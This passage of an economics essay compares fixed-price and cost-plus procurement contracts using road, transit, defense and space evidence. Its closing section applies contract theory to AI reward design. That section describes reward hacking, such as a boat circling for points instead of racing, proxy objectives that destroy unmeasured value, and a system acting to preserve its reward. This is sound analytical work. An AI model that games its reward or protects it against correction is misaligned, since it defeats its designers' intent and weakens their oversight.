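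Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis also conclude that adaptation costs are much larger than the markups contractors earn from private information and market power. That would matter because most research on procurement, including Laffont and Tirole's, is about limiting those markups. In the working paper, the median expected profit was 3.6% of Caltrans's estimate across all bids, but 11.9% among winning bids, and Caltrans pays only the winner. The median adaptation cost on the same basis was at least 14.6%, which is not much larger than 11.9%. Contractors' published accounts suggest lower profits. Granite Construction, the largest bidder, reported a net margin of 2.91%, although an accounting margin differs from the paper's measure in many ways.

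Even if the two are of similar size, the result fits the theory of cost sharing. Caltrans gets 4.7 bidders per job, close to the five in the earlier example, where sharing costs saved the buyer less than 0.1 compared with a fixed price. Such a buyer has more to gain from better drawings or a quicker way to settle changes than from a cleverer payment formula.

All 414 contracts in the paving study paid unit prices, so the study can't show what the same changes would have cost under cost-plus, or whether the buyer would gain from switching. The researchers did not try to separate the costs of haggling from those of disruption. Cost-plus would avoid many of the arguments about price, but the trucks would still have queued while laborers scraped out the latex. In the earlier worked example, a fixed price saved 10 on production. Adaptation costs of 10 would cancel that saving only if cost-plus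 eliminated all of them, including the disruption.

The estimates don't justify abandoning fixed prices for fairly standard jobs such as paving. Changing a contract probably costs more on projects like the Big Dig, where the design itself was wrong, but a sample of paving jobs can't show how much more.

### Which contracts buyers choose

If renegotiation is costly, experienced buyers should use fixed prices less often on complex work, as private owners in Northern California seem to have done. Those owners negotiated 43% of their building contracts, but the records don't show how many of the negotiated contracts were cost-plus. Barbosa mistakenly cites the 43% as the share of private building contracts that were cost-plus.

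US Air Force contracts for jet engines provide more direct evidence because they record the pricing terms. Crocker and Reynolds (1993), in *The Efficiency of Incomplete Contracts*, start from a trade-off similar to the one in the Bajari-Tadelis model. A more complete contract leaves each side less room to take advantage of the other later, but it costs more to write. They test this on data that follow the same parties over time, using the pricing terms to measure how complete each contract was. According to Barbosa's summary, they find that cost-plus is common in the first stages of an engine's production, when both sides expect surprises and value flexibility.

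Reynolds (1989) had studied the same contracts in his doctoral thesis, which Crocker supervised. He looked at three influences on how tightly the two sides wrote a contract:

- how far in the future the contractor had to perform
- how uncertain the technology was
- what reputation the firm had

If the theory is right, the time until delivery and the buyer's trust in the supplier should both matter. An engine due in five years is harder to price than one due next spring, and a buyer has less need for a tight contract with a supplier it trusts.

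Trust also depends on whether two firms expect to work together again. In 2004, Kenneth Corts and Jasjit Singh studied how repeated dealings affect the choice of contract in offshore drilling, and Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis list that study among those that emphasize adaptation costs. In theory, trust could shift the choice either way, because it makes both kinds of contract cheaper.

Officials' workload, as well as the characteristics of the job, can affect the type of contract and the likelihood of renegotiation. *Contracting officer workload, incomplete contracting, and contractual terms* uses 150,000 contracts from 85 US federal procurement offices over 11 years. When officials retired and left their colleagues with more work, the office relied less on competition and firm-fixed-price contracts, renegotiation became more likely, and costs rose. Retirements are unrelated to how complex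 a purchase is, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of simple and complex jobs.

The result fits the idea that planning takes time and effort. An official with too many files has less time to write a full specification, and a vague specification makes a fixed price less attractive. The result also means that some federal agencies use flexible contracts because they are short of staff, even for work that officials with more time could have specified. A rule such as Executive Order 14402 would stop some of these contracts without giving officials more time to write the specifications that fixed prices need.

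### Choices that fit the theory

Crocker and Reynolds conclude that the parties chose how complete to make their contracts in order to "minimize the economic costs associated with contractual exchange". Their evidence is that the choices varied as the theory predicts. They did not compare an engine's cost under one type of contract with its cost under another, which nobody can observe directly because each purchase happens only once. A buyer's choices might vary as predicted even if the buyer used cost-plus too often, or supervised it so badly that a fixed price would have been cheaper.

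Other theories can explain the same pattern. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis think reputation plays a role when private owners negotiate with large, experienced contractors. But large contractors also work for many buyers, and Barbosa's model predicts weak incentives in that case. His example of such a firm is Granite Construction, the largest bidder in the paving study.

Barbosa argues that Bajari and Tadelis's theory implies the US should drop the rules that push federal agencies toward competitive bidding and fixed prices, while his own theory can justify keeping them. Finding that cost-plus contracts are common among large contractors wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both theories predict it. It would help to know whether a contractor with many customers gets cost-plus terms even on simple jobs, which Barbosa's theory predicts and the Bajari-Tadelis model does not.

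Results are also hard to compare because buyers choose the contract type. If they use cost-plus only for jobs they expect to go wrong, those jobs will overrun more often, even if cost-plus was the right choice each time. The paving study avoids this problem because Caltrans used the same type of contract throughout, but that also means the study can't be used to compare contract types.

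## Whether fixed prices lower what the buyer finally pays

A fixed price lowers the buyer's final bill only if the contractor's extra savings exceed the premium it charges for bearing the risk. Most of the evidence on both comes from roads, because governments sign thousands of similar road contracts and keep detailed records.

### How contractors respond to deadlines

The effort rule predicts that a contractor will work harder if it bears more of the consequences. Deadlines are a convenient way to test this, because a state can't see effort but can easily see when a road is finished. *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk* (Lewis and Bajari, 2011) studies highway contracts in Minnesota, where state engineers file daily reports on the weather, delays, and the hours the contractor planned and actually worked.

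Each contract limits the number of working days. The engineer counts a day if the contractor could reasonably have worked on it, and can leave it out if bad weather or a mistake in the state's design interfered. A contractor that exceeds the limit owes a fixed penalty for each extra day.

In Lewis and Bajari's model, the contractor chooses its crew and equipment before it learns how much labor the job needs, so afterwards it can only change how many hours the crew works. Long days mean higher wages, and short days mean renting the equipment for longer. The cheapest working day is

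hours per day = √(cost of one more day ÷ (crew size × wage increase for each added hour))

Suppose a crew of 20 has 50 working days to finish a job. Equipment costs $3,200 a day, and each hour added to the working day raises everyone's hourly wage by $2.50, or $50 across the crew. Without a penalty, the cheapest working day is √(3,200 ÷ 50) = 8 hours. A late penalty of $1,800 a day raises the cost of a late day, before wages, to $5,000, which makes a 10-hour day worthwhile, but only if the job would otherwise finish late.

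| Labor the job needs | Working day with a deadline | Finish with a deadline | Finish if every day costs $1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,200 hours | 8 hours | Day 45 | Day 36 |
| 9,000 hours | 9 hours | Day 50 | Day 45 |
| 12,000 hours | 10 hours | Day 60 | Day 60 |

Any job that needs between 8,000 and 10,000 hours of labor finishes exactly on the deadline, day 50, because the contractor speeds up just enough to avoid the penalty. Lewis and Bajari found this pattern in Minnesota, where many jobs finished exactly on the deadline even though luck varied smoothly from job to job. Contractors worked harder after setbacks and were less likely to finish late when the penalty was larger.

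The table also shows that a contractor ahead of its deadline has no reason to hurry, although drivers are still stuck in traffic. Lewis and Bajari estimated the cost of speeding up from the contractors' choices, then simulated other contracts. With the cost of traffic delays included, Minnesota's deadlines produced a gain of about $26,000 on a $1.2 million contract, compared with no time incentive. Charging the contractor 10% of that traffic cost for every day of work would produce a gain of $267,000, or about 22% of the contract's value. The standard deviation of the contractor's payment would be only $12,000, so in this case a much stronger incentive adds little risk.

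The simulation probably understates the long-run gain, because contractors in it can't bring in bigger crews or more equipment. It also assumes that state inspectors catch shoddy work done in a hurry. Minnesota's existing penalties are weaker than they look, since engineers often waive them once the road is safe to use.

California awarded some highway contracts based on both price and promised completion time. *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives* (Lewis and Bajari, 2011) compared these with otherwise similar contracts from 2003 to 2008 and found that contractors finished 30–40% faster on the time-incentive contracts. Contractors facing strong time incentives placed rush orders for materials, used large crews and sometimes worked 24 hours a day. Inspectors recorded no more quality violations than on ordinary contracts.

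California paid more for the faster contracts, but drivers saved more in travel time than the state spent. The studies show that contractors deliver more of whatever the contract rewards, but not how far a contractor would cut its costs if it could keep the savings.

### Fixed-price and cost-plus contracts in French cities

French urban transport allows a more direct comparison. Cities there use only two types of contract with the companies that run their networks, fixed-price and cost-plus. Gagnepain, Ivaldi and Martimort (2013) report in *The Cost of Contract Renegotiation* that subsidies are higher after a cost-plus contract than after a fixed-price one.

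Cities with fixed-price contracts would be expected to pay lower subsidies if fixed prices made operators more efficient. The same pattern would be expected if fixed prices made no difference, because in Laffont and Tirole's theory efficient operators choose fixed prices and inefficient ones choose reimbursement. A city with an expensive operator would then pay a large subsidy under any contract.

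Gagnepain and his colleagues deal with this by using the contracts to estimate a theoretical model in which the operator knows more than the city and the two sides can renegotiate. They conclude that if cities could commit more firmly to their contracts, the total gain would be significant but would go mostly to the operators. Firmer commitment may therefore make a city's transport system more efficient without saving its taxpayers much money. This French result differs from the earlier example of a menu with two contracts, where renegotiation helped the low-cost contractor at the buyer's expense, so a firm commitment would have benefited the buyer.

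### Why simple jobs make fixed prices look good

The French subsidies illustrate a selection problem that affects almost every comparison of contract types. Suppose an agency buys 100 simple jobs and 100 complex ones. Simple jobs finish 2% over the award price and complex ones 12% over, whatever the contract. If the agency uses fixed prices for 80 of the simple jobs and 20 of the complex ones, its fixed-price jobs overrun by 4% on average and its other jobs by 10%. The difference comes entirely from which jobs were given fixed prices.

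Florida's guidelines for road contracts tell project managers to use fixed prices for projects with "low risk of unforeseen conditions". For other small and medium-sized jobs, the state pays unit prices, as California does for paving, so it bears the risk that a job needs more asphalt or more days than the engineers planned. Under either type of contract, the state pays extra for tasks that weren't in the contract.

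Luo and Takahashi (2022), in *Bidding for Contracts under Uncertain Demand*, examined the contracts Florida awarded from 2004 to 2014. Average overruns were 3.5 times as large under unit prices as under fixed prices. But after accounting for the engineers' cost estimates and other recorded features of each job, they found no statistically significant difference in the final payment.

This still leaves out anything a project manager knows about a job that isn't in the records. To allow for this, Luo and Takahashi used the workload of the district office, which affects the choice of contract but shouldn't make a particular bridge harder to repair. Their results suggest that hidden risks raise contractors' costs under a fixed price but not under unit prices, as one would expect if contractors charge for bearing risk.

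Unit prices can also lead the state to pick the more expensive firm. Suppose the state's engineers expect a job to take 100 days. One firm expects to need 100 days and bids $810,000 plus $1,000 a day. A slower firm expects to need 130 days and bids $700,000 plus $2,000 a day. If the state compares the bids at 100 days, the slower firm wins, $900,000 to $910,000. If both firms' forecasts are right, the state then pays the slower firm $960,000, which is $50,000 more than the other firm would have charged.

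| | Bid, at 100 days | Final payment |
|---|---|---|
| Faster firm | $910,000 | $910,000 |
| Slower firm | $900,000 | $960,000 |

The slower firm wins and costs the state $50,000 more. Under a fixed price, it would have had to bid $960,000 to collect the same amount and would have lost. With the same bids, about 10% of unit-price contracts in Florida would have gone to a different bidder if the state had known the final quantities when it chose the winner.

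Luo and Takahashi weighed these two effects in a model of how firms bid. They estimate that switching Florida's unit-price jobs to fixed prices would raise the state's costs by 1.39% on the less risky jobs and by 2.48% on the riskier ones. Fixed prices do well in their model when there is little risk, which supports the state's guidelines. The estimates also mean that the choice of contract matters much less than the gap in overruns suggests.

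The Florida comparison doesn't show what would happen if a buyer moved from cost-plus to a fixed price. A contractor paid by unit prices already keeps whatever it saves on each ton of asphalt, so switching to a fixed price adds risk but gives it little new reason to economize.

### What contractors charge for uncertainty

The clearest measure of what contractors charge for bearing risk comes from a case where the buyer took some of the risk back. *Procurement Choices and Infrastructure Costs* (Makovšek and Bridge, 2021) describes Georgia Kosmopoulou and Xueqi Zhou's study of asphalt contracts in Oklahoma. Asphalt is made from oil, and the price of oil can change a lot between the bid and the work. The state began to compensate contractors automatically if the price rose by more than 3%. Between August 2006 and June 2009, it paid out a net 5.05% of the value of the items covered by the policy.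 The winning bids for those items fell by 11.7%, so the state saved more than twice what it spent.

No contractor can control the price of oil, so making it bear that risk only raises its bid. This is an argument for fixed prices that adjust with a materials price index. It does not apply to costs the contractor can control.

Buyers can also reduce the uncertainty by publishing their own cost estimates. Oklahoma started publishing its engineers' estimates for each part of a job, while neighboring Texas did not change its policy. Bids for asphalt paving stayed the same, since any paving firm already knows what paving costs. Average bids for bridge work fell by 9.6%, probably because the estimates helped bidders, who can't see the soil or hidden damage before they start. The study did not cover how prices changed after award.

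### The price of certainty on large roads

For large roads, the best evidence comes from public-private partnerships, in which a private company finances, builds and maintains a road for many years, and the government or drivers repay it over time. The company usually hires a builder at a fixed price with a fixed completion date. The builder bids without even an outline design and has to produce one itself, so it takes on nearly all the construction risk.

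Frédéric Blanc-Brude, Hugh Goldsmith and Timo Välilä compared 56 of these contracts with 101 traditional ones in the European Union, worth €20–300 million each. Under most of the traditional contracts, the government paid unit prices for a road it had already designed. Makovšek and Bridge call this "cost-plus", but the contractor's own costs don't affect the payment. After allowing for terrain, road type, the share of bridges and tunnels, project size and country, the researchers found that the partnerships cost 24% more per lane-kilometer at award.

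Makovšek and Bridge compare that premium with the overruns the buyer avoids. In nine samples of traditional contracts, whose average project size ranged from about $1 million to about $200 million, the average overrun was between 4% and a little over 9%. Overruns were not noticeably worse on the larger projects. For partnerships, they rely mainly on a sample of 75 privately financed projects worldwide. Builders finished 54 of these exactly on the agreed price, 18 above it and three below it, for an average overrun of 2.6%. They use a rounded figure of 2% for the comparison.

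| | Traditional contract | Partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Price at award | 100 | 124 |
| Average overrun | 9% at most | About 2% |
| Final price | 109 at most | About 126.5 |

On these figures, the partnership is still about 16% more expensive when the road opens. The average overrun on traditional contracts would have to be 26.5% for the two to cost the same. Adaptation costs don't make up the difference, because contractors who expect haggling and disruption already include those costs in their bids for traditional contracts.

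The comparison has some weaknesses. The 24% comes from one set of projects and the overruns from several others, so nobody has followed the same roads from award to completion. A partnership also differs from a traditional contract in more than pricing, because its owner has to maintain the road and might build it better to save on repairs. Makovšek and Bridge think better construction is unlikely to explain the premium. Britain's National Audit Office found that hospitals built under partnerships were not of higher quality, and Germany's audit court concluded the same about motorways. Two audits are limited evidence, but they are better than assuming that partnerships build to a higher standard.

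Part of the premium may come from asking a builder to bid on a road that nobody has designed yet. Under a design-build contract, one firm designs and builds the road from an outline design, usually for a fixed price. Evidence on these contracts suggests that buyers get little certainty in return for the premium. In a US sample of 291 highway projects, the average overrun was 4.1% on traditional contracts and 2.8% to 4.0% on design-build ones, and the differences were not statistically significant. One reason is that the buyer can still change the scope of the work after agreeing on a fixed price. Such changes caused half of the growth in cost on 45 large design-build projects in the Netherlands.

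Makovšek and Bridge argue that contractors charge so much to guarantee a price because they don't know how likely problems are. Investors can look up how similar assets have performed over decades, but builders typically hold a workshop at which experienced staff guess how likely each problem is and what it would cost. The worst problems are rare but enormous. In 1991, for example, during construction of the undersea link across Denmark's Great Belt, water broke into a tunnel and flooded a boring machine because a worker had left a bulkhead door open.

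A government with many projects can bear such risks much more easily. In four of the road samples, the standard deviation of overruns was between 8% and 12%. Suppose a transport department buys 100 roads at $10 million each, and each road's cost has a standard deviation of 10%. If the overruns are unrelated, the standard deviation of the whole $1 billion program is only $10 million, or 1%. Paying 16% extra on every road to avoid cost variations that mostly cancel out is a bad deal. Paying the extra might make sense for a small town building its only bridge, or if one event, such as a surge in steel prices, would raise the cost of every road at once.

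### How large can the premium be?

A 2019 working paper by Valentin Bolotnyy and Shoshana Vasserman, which Makovšek and Bridge discuss, gives a much higher estimate of what buyers pay for certainty. They studied 440 bridge maintenance projects in Massachusetts, worth $2.7 million on average, and simulated a switch from unit prices to a fixed price that could never change. In the simulation, the average winning bid rose by 133%.

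That is about 50 times the increase Luo and Takahashi found for risky jobs in Florida. Makovšek and Bridge suggest that the result may depend partly on the model's assumption that a firm dislikes a given gamble equally whatever its wealth. But Luo and Takahashi make the same assumption and find a small increase, so it can't be the whole explanation. Another difference is that bidders in the Massachusetts model all have the same information about the final quantities and differ only in cost, whereas bidders in the Florida model also disagree about the quantities.

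The Florida figure is much easier to believe. Florida has bought hundreds of road and bridge jobs at fixed prices, and Luo and Takahashi found no sign that it paid more for them. The state would have noticed if its bids had more than doubled. Most of those jobs were simple, so the premium on complex ones is probably higher than 2.48%.

### Development work at a fixed price

A contractor's risk is much greater when it has to develop something new than when it does familiar work such as building roads. Two American programs that used fixed prices for development work had very different results.

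In 2018, the US Air Force agreed to pay Boeing a fixed price of about $3.9 billion to turn two 747s into presidential aircraft. By the end of 2023, Boeing had reported losses of more than $2 billion on the program. Under a cost-plus contract, the government would have paid most of those costs. Boeing's shareholders bore them instead, so the fixed price protected the buyer's budget, as its supporters say it should. It did not prevent delivery from slipping by several years, and it is impossible to say whether Boeing spent less than it would have under cost-plus.

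The Air Force can't count on such a bargain twice. If a contractor underestimates the work and loses money, the buyer has paid less than the work cost only because of that mistake. Other firms can see the loss, and they have good reason to ask for more money on the next development contract or not to bid.

NASA's commercial crew program, which pays companies to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, allows a closer comparison because two firms were hired for the same job under the same type of contract. In 2014, NASA awarded fixed-price contracts worth up to $4.2 billion to Boeing and up to $2.6 billion to SpaceX. SpaceX first carried astronauts in May 2020. Boeing first did so in June 2024, and NASA decided to bring the capsule back without its crew. By then Boeing had lost more than $1.5 billion on the program.

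The contract type can't explain why one firm succeeded and the other struggled. It did determine who paid the extra costs, and NASA could wait for Boeing because it had a second supplier. NASA's bargaining position was weaker before either firm had flown a crew. Its inspector general reported in 2019 that the agency had agreed to pay Boeing $287 million above the contract's fixed prices, in part because NASA feared a gap in flights to the station. A fixed price is less firm if the buyer needs the product and can't get it elsewhere.

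The US Defense Department has moved a large part of its spending in the same direction, mostly through fixed-price incentive contracts. According to a 2021 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, obligations on these contracts rose from $1.3 billion in fiscal 2010 (17% of the total for major defense programs) to $32 billion in 2019 (49%). At the time of the review, the department had not assessed the effect of this change.

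Based on the dollar figures, total obligations rose from under $8 billion to about $65 billion, far faster than the defense budget, so the figures for the two years probably don't cover the same range of contracts. Even so, the department used one type of contract for about half of this spending without checking whether it worked.

It would be difficult to check whether fixed prices save the buyer money, because programs tend to move to fixed prices as they mature. The tenth batch of a fighter aircraft is easier to price and less likely to overrun than the first. A useful assessment would have to compare the final price, the delivery date and what the buyer received across programs at the same stage of development. Comparing only overruns would favor the contracts with the most padding in the original price.

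## What carries over from contracts to AI objectives

A buyer writing a contract has to state what it wants in terms that an accountant or a court can check. Engineers training an AI system have a similar task. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, they write a reward function that scores the system's behavior, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The reward function is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the engineers want.

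### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that reward functions leave things out for much the same reasons as contracts do. A complete contract would state what the contractor receives for every action in every circumstance, and real contracts never do. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. OpenAI had the same problem when it trained a system on a boat-racing video game and used the game's points as the reward. The boat went in circles hitting targets that earned points and never finished the race.

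The paper pairs the reasons as follows.

| Why contracts are incomplete | Why reward functions are incomplete |
|---|---|
| The parties can't think of every circumstance | Designers can't either, so the system causes side effects |
| Thinking through and drafting more terms costs too much | Engineering a fuller reward costs too much |
| Nobody can describe a term clearly or prove a breach | No known technique can teach the system that term |
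| The parties expect to renegotiate | Designers expect to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a court to fill the gaps | Designers expect a third party to fill the gaps |
| One side withholds information for its own advantage | Designers hide information to improve learning, or a system acts to preserve its reward |

The last pair matches least closely, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge, because nobody bargains with a machine over its reward. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable" and that designers should plan for them. A designer who will soon know more may do better to write a rough reward now and revise it later, just as in the Bajari-Tadelis model the buyer of a complex project plans less and expects changes.

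Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, apply the idea to large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. Their "contract" pairs an action by the model with a reward for it. In the usual training method, people pick the better of two answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. The reward therefore reflects only the situations those people saw. A model rewarded for helpful answers may learn to write long ones, because those tend to score well. Stanczak and colleagues want developers to borrow from the norms and institutions that help people cope with incomplete contracts, but they deliberately leave out the technical details.

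*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) trains an agent to respond to a linear contract when it takes on math problems and can use a smaller or a larger language model. A simulated buyer tried 21 possible shares over 3,000 rounds and settled on one close to the theoretical best, which shows that the theory works on an agent trained to fit it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's behavior can respond to it, and proposes measuring that response instead of assuming it.

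### Strong pay for a measured task

In the effort rule, the contractor's only job was to cut costs. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies agents with several jobs, only some of which the principal can measure. Its leading example is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

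Suppose the buyer in the effort example also cares about workmanship it can't measure, such as the quality of the pipework behind the walls. The contractor does this work reasonably well without extra pay, but effort spent finding savings takes attention away from it. Each unit of that effort still lowers the cost by 1, but it now also lowers the value of the work to the buyer by 0.6.

| Contractor's share b | Effort on savings | Saving, less the cost of effort | Loss in workmanship | Net gain |
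|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cost-plus) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 4.4 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 15 | 9.4 | 9 | 0.4 |
| 1 (fixed price) | 20 | 10 | 12 | −2 |

The fixed price was the best contract when only cost mattered, but here it is worse than cost-plus. The best share is 0.4, which is the value of a unit of measured effort (1) minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces (0.6). Holmstrom and Milgrom derive this rule in a general form, with a further reduction if the agent dislikes risk and the measurement is noisy. If the displaced work is worth more than the saving, the best incentive can be a penalty. The incentive should be stronger when one task makes the other easier, as when careful measuring both wastes less timber and gives a better fit.

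In an extreme case, it is best to offer no incentive. Home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and can be very disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often include one. If a contractor can move its attention freely between punctuality and things the homeowner can't measure, such as courtesy and attention to detail, any bonus for punctuality will lead it to neglect the rest. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the homeowner should pay a flat amount, even to a contractor that doesn't mind risk. Commercial buyers can use bonuses because their projects are more standardized and they can specify and monitor quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention another possible reason that home renovation contracts lack these bonuses. Homeowners change their plans so often that a deadline clause would soon be void.

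The flat payment in this result has no incentive power, so its procurement equivalent is cost-plus with a fixed fee, the opposite of a fixed-price contract. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that Laffont and Tirole also found that concern for quality helps explain why buyers use cost-plus.

The argument holds only if the contractor does some decent work without incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point and will divide that effort as the principal asks. Someone who worked only for incentive pay would do nothing in return for a flat payment.

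Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the lesson from contracts to AI with the example of a self-driving car. Designers can easily reward the car for arriving quickly, but they have no good way to reward it for accommodating other drivers. The designers may have to weaken the reward for speed so that the unreliable reward for accommodating others still has some effect.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts the model to AI training. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities. Its weight on a measured quality is λ times the evaluator's reward plus 1 − λ times the designers' true valuation. An unmeasured quality gets only the second term. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, the evaluator measures only one and rewards it at its true value, and the quality achieved grows with the square root of effort. With λ at 0.5,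 the agent puts 80% of its effort into the measured quality, and the designers lose about 5% of the achievable value. With λ at 0.9, it puts 99% there, and they lose 23%.

Wang and Huang present this as proof that reward hacking, or scoring high in a way the designers didn't want, is a structural result of training and can't simply be patched. The proof is sound for their agent, but their model fixes total effort, so incentives can misdirect the agent but never make it achieve more. The model therefore can't show how strong an incentive should be, though the table above can. Wang and Huang leave testing their predictions to future work.

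### An objective that never lets up

The contractor in the multitask example stops at 8 units because more effort isn't worth its while. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes a system that instead keeps pushing its proxy objective as high as it can. People care about several attributes of the world, but the proxy covers only some of them, and limited resources force a trade-off.

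Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are hard, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. The table shows one possible path, with illustrative starting values.

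| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score and the total value rise together until every attribute is at 5. After that, the score keeps rising while the value falls, and over the last 1% of the score, the value drops by almost 12%. The designers could not have seen this drop from the score alone.

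The damage in this example has a limit, but in the paper's main theorem the total value can fall without limit. The theorem assumes that people always want more of every attribute, that lowering an attribute always frees resources for the others, and that the proxy never changes. It then needs two conditions:

- For any level of value, the states that are both possible and at least that valuable form a closed and bounded set (a compact set). Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
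- At least one attribute outside the proxy can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, for any given level of value, the system ends up below that level if the floor for the neglected attribute is low enough. The first condition holds, for example, if value and resource use each add up across attributes, each extra unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less value than the last, and the resources needed for another unit of an attribute never get close to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that their recommendation example meets the theorem's conditions, but it doesn't meet all the assumptions. Its resource limit applies to the squares of the attributes, so negative values use up resources too, and the system has no reason to push diversity or well-being below zero.

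If something stops the neglected attribute from falling far, the loss is limited however hard the system optimizes. Summaries that say any incomplete objective leads to disaster leave out this second condition, that the attribute must be able to fall far. Building inspectors limit how far workmanship can fall by enforcing the building code. A fixed-price contractor may do the least that the code allows, and how bad that is depends on the code.

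Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to stop the system from changing anything outside its proxy, so that every gain in the score is a real gain. In the example, this would prevent any improvement, because the starting state already uses all the resources. The second is to revise the proxy regularly so that it covers the attributes that matter most at the time. In the example, designers who did this would keep revenue and engagement in the proxy until all four attributes reached 5, the best possible outcome. This outcome is guaranteed only if the system wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. If the system might waste resources, switching it off immediately gives the best worst-case outcome.

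A proxy can also fail by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for reaching an intermediate goal can keep a system there permanently, because the system gets more reward by collecting the small one repeatedly than by moving on. A contractor paid by the hour has a similar reason not to finish.

### The comparison item by item

The table lists the main parallels. Those marked as inferences go beyond what the named papers claim.

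| Contracts | AI training | Who draws the parallel | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price formula | Training objective | Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield; Stanczak and colleagues | A contractor can spend its pay on other things |
| Incentive power | Optimization pressure | Inference from Holmstrom and Milgrom | A contract sets the share directly, while pressure also depends on how long and how well the system optimizes |
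| Completeness | Coverage of the objective | Wang and Huang | Completeness is the chance that no change is needed, and coverage is the part of what matters that affects the score |
| Renegotiation | Retraining or human correction | Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield | Developers don't normally need the system's consent |
| Building code | Hard limits on behavior | Inference from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Inspectors know which attributes to check |

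A contractor with a 0.4 share of savings tries less hard to cut costs than one with a full share because it weighs its pay against the effort. A system that only maximizes its score has nothing to weigh the score against, so halving every reward doesn't change its choices. To weaken the incentive, designers have to add a competing term or stop optimizing early. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), which treats a language model as the agent in a contract problem, includes such a term, which favors keeping a range of answers open. Experiments on optimization pressure are a better guide than contract theory to how strong the term should be.

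**Completeness.** Wang and Huang argue that coverage shrinks as AI systems get more tools, because designers have to check how the tools work together as well as individually. If every pair interacts, five tools bring at least 15 qualities to check and 20 tools bring at least 210. An evaluation that covers three qualities per tool would cover everything in the first case and 29% in the second. They reject using one overall score for the whole job because a single number gives feedback in only one dimension. But in their own model, the designers' true valuation is also a single number, and a system trained on it would have no distortion. Distortion depends on which qualities affect the score, and one well-informed evaluator might capture many of them.

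**Renegotiation.** A developer that retrains a model doesn't have to negotiate the price of the change, though it still pays for new training and testing. In the Bajari-Tadelis model, cheaper changes strengthen the case for strong incentives, so the analogy seems to favor optimizing hard and correcting often. But a contractor who finds an arena where the drawings show open ground has to stop and tell the buyer. When a proxy objective goes wrong, optimization continues and the score rises, so retraining helps only if someone notices the problem.

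A buyer can also undermine an incentive by changing the terms after signing. For example, a low-cost contractor may pick the shared-cost contract because it expects a better offer later. With AI models, changing the rewards during training may instead help. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) train one model, the solver, to solve programming problems and another, the auditor, to flag wrong solutions. The developers want a reliable solver that the auditor rarely has to check, but with fixed rewards the pair never settles into that state. Once the solver is reliable, checking is wasted effort, so the auditor checks less, and the solver again gains by submitting bad answers. A controller that keeps adjusting both models' rewards can hold them near the desired state because they adapt only gradually. In tests on the small language model Qwen2.5-7B,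 this method reduced false answers on programming benchmarks by up to 52%. Models that could anticipate the adjustments might, like the contractor, change their behavior to get better rewards later.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A contractor has its own interests before it meets the buyer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that an AI system is different, since its designers set its goal and in principle share it. But once they have trained it on a reward that differs from what they want, the designers and the system are still in conflict, and each does well at the other's expense. Unlike a buyer, the designers caused the conflict themselves, so better training can remove it.

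Dislike of effort also has no obvious counterpart in AI systems. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that most people dislike work, but that designers could in theory write reward functions that prevent AI systems from shirking. They also warn against assuming that economic models of people will fit AI systems, because evidence on how the systems behave is thin and developers can't be sure what a trained model is optimizing. The multitask argument needs effort only to force a choice between tasks, and limited computation does that for an AI system.

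A contractor can turn down a job for a better offer elsewhere, an option a language model doesn't have. Stanczak and colleagues describe a model as implicitly accepting or rejecting a contract, but by rejection they mean that training fails to produce the desired output. The contractor's freedom to refuse creates an information rent, and without that freedom there is no reason to offer a menu of contracts. The premium for bearing risk has no counterpart either, since a model has no money to lose.

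Private information does have a counterpart in AI. According to *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025), an organization that adopts a pre-trained model can't tell how well aligned it is, much as an employer can't see an applicant's ability. The organization can test the model first, which economists call screening. It is harder to say whether AI systems could profit from what people can't see. Robin Hanson argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that one prominent fear about AI, that systems will gain more and more at people's expense, doesn't fit the large economic literature on agents. Carlier and Davidson replied in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* that the literature's models describe different situations and are too sensitive to their assumptions to settle the matter. They think AI systems could earn some rents, and that new models might show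 how much. Hanson answered that those who say AI is radically different bear the burden of argument.

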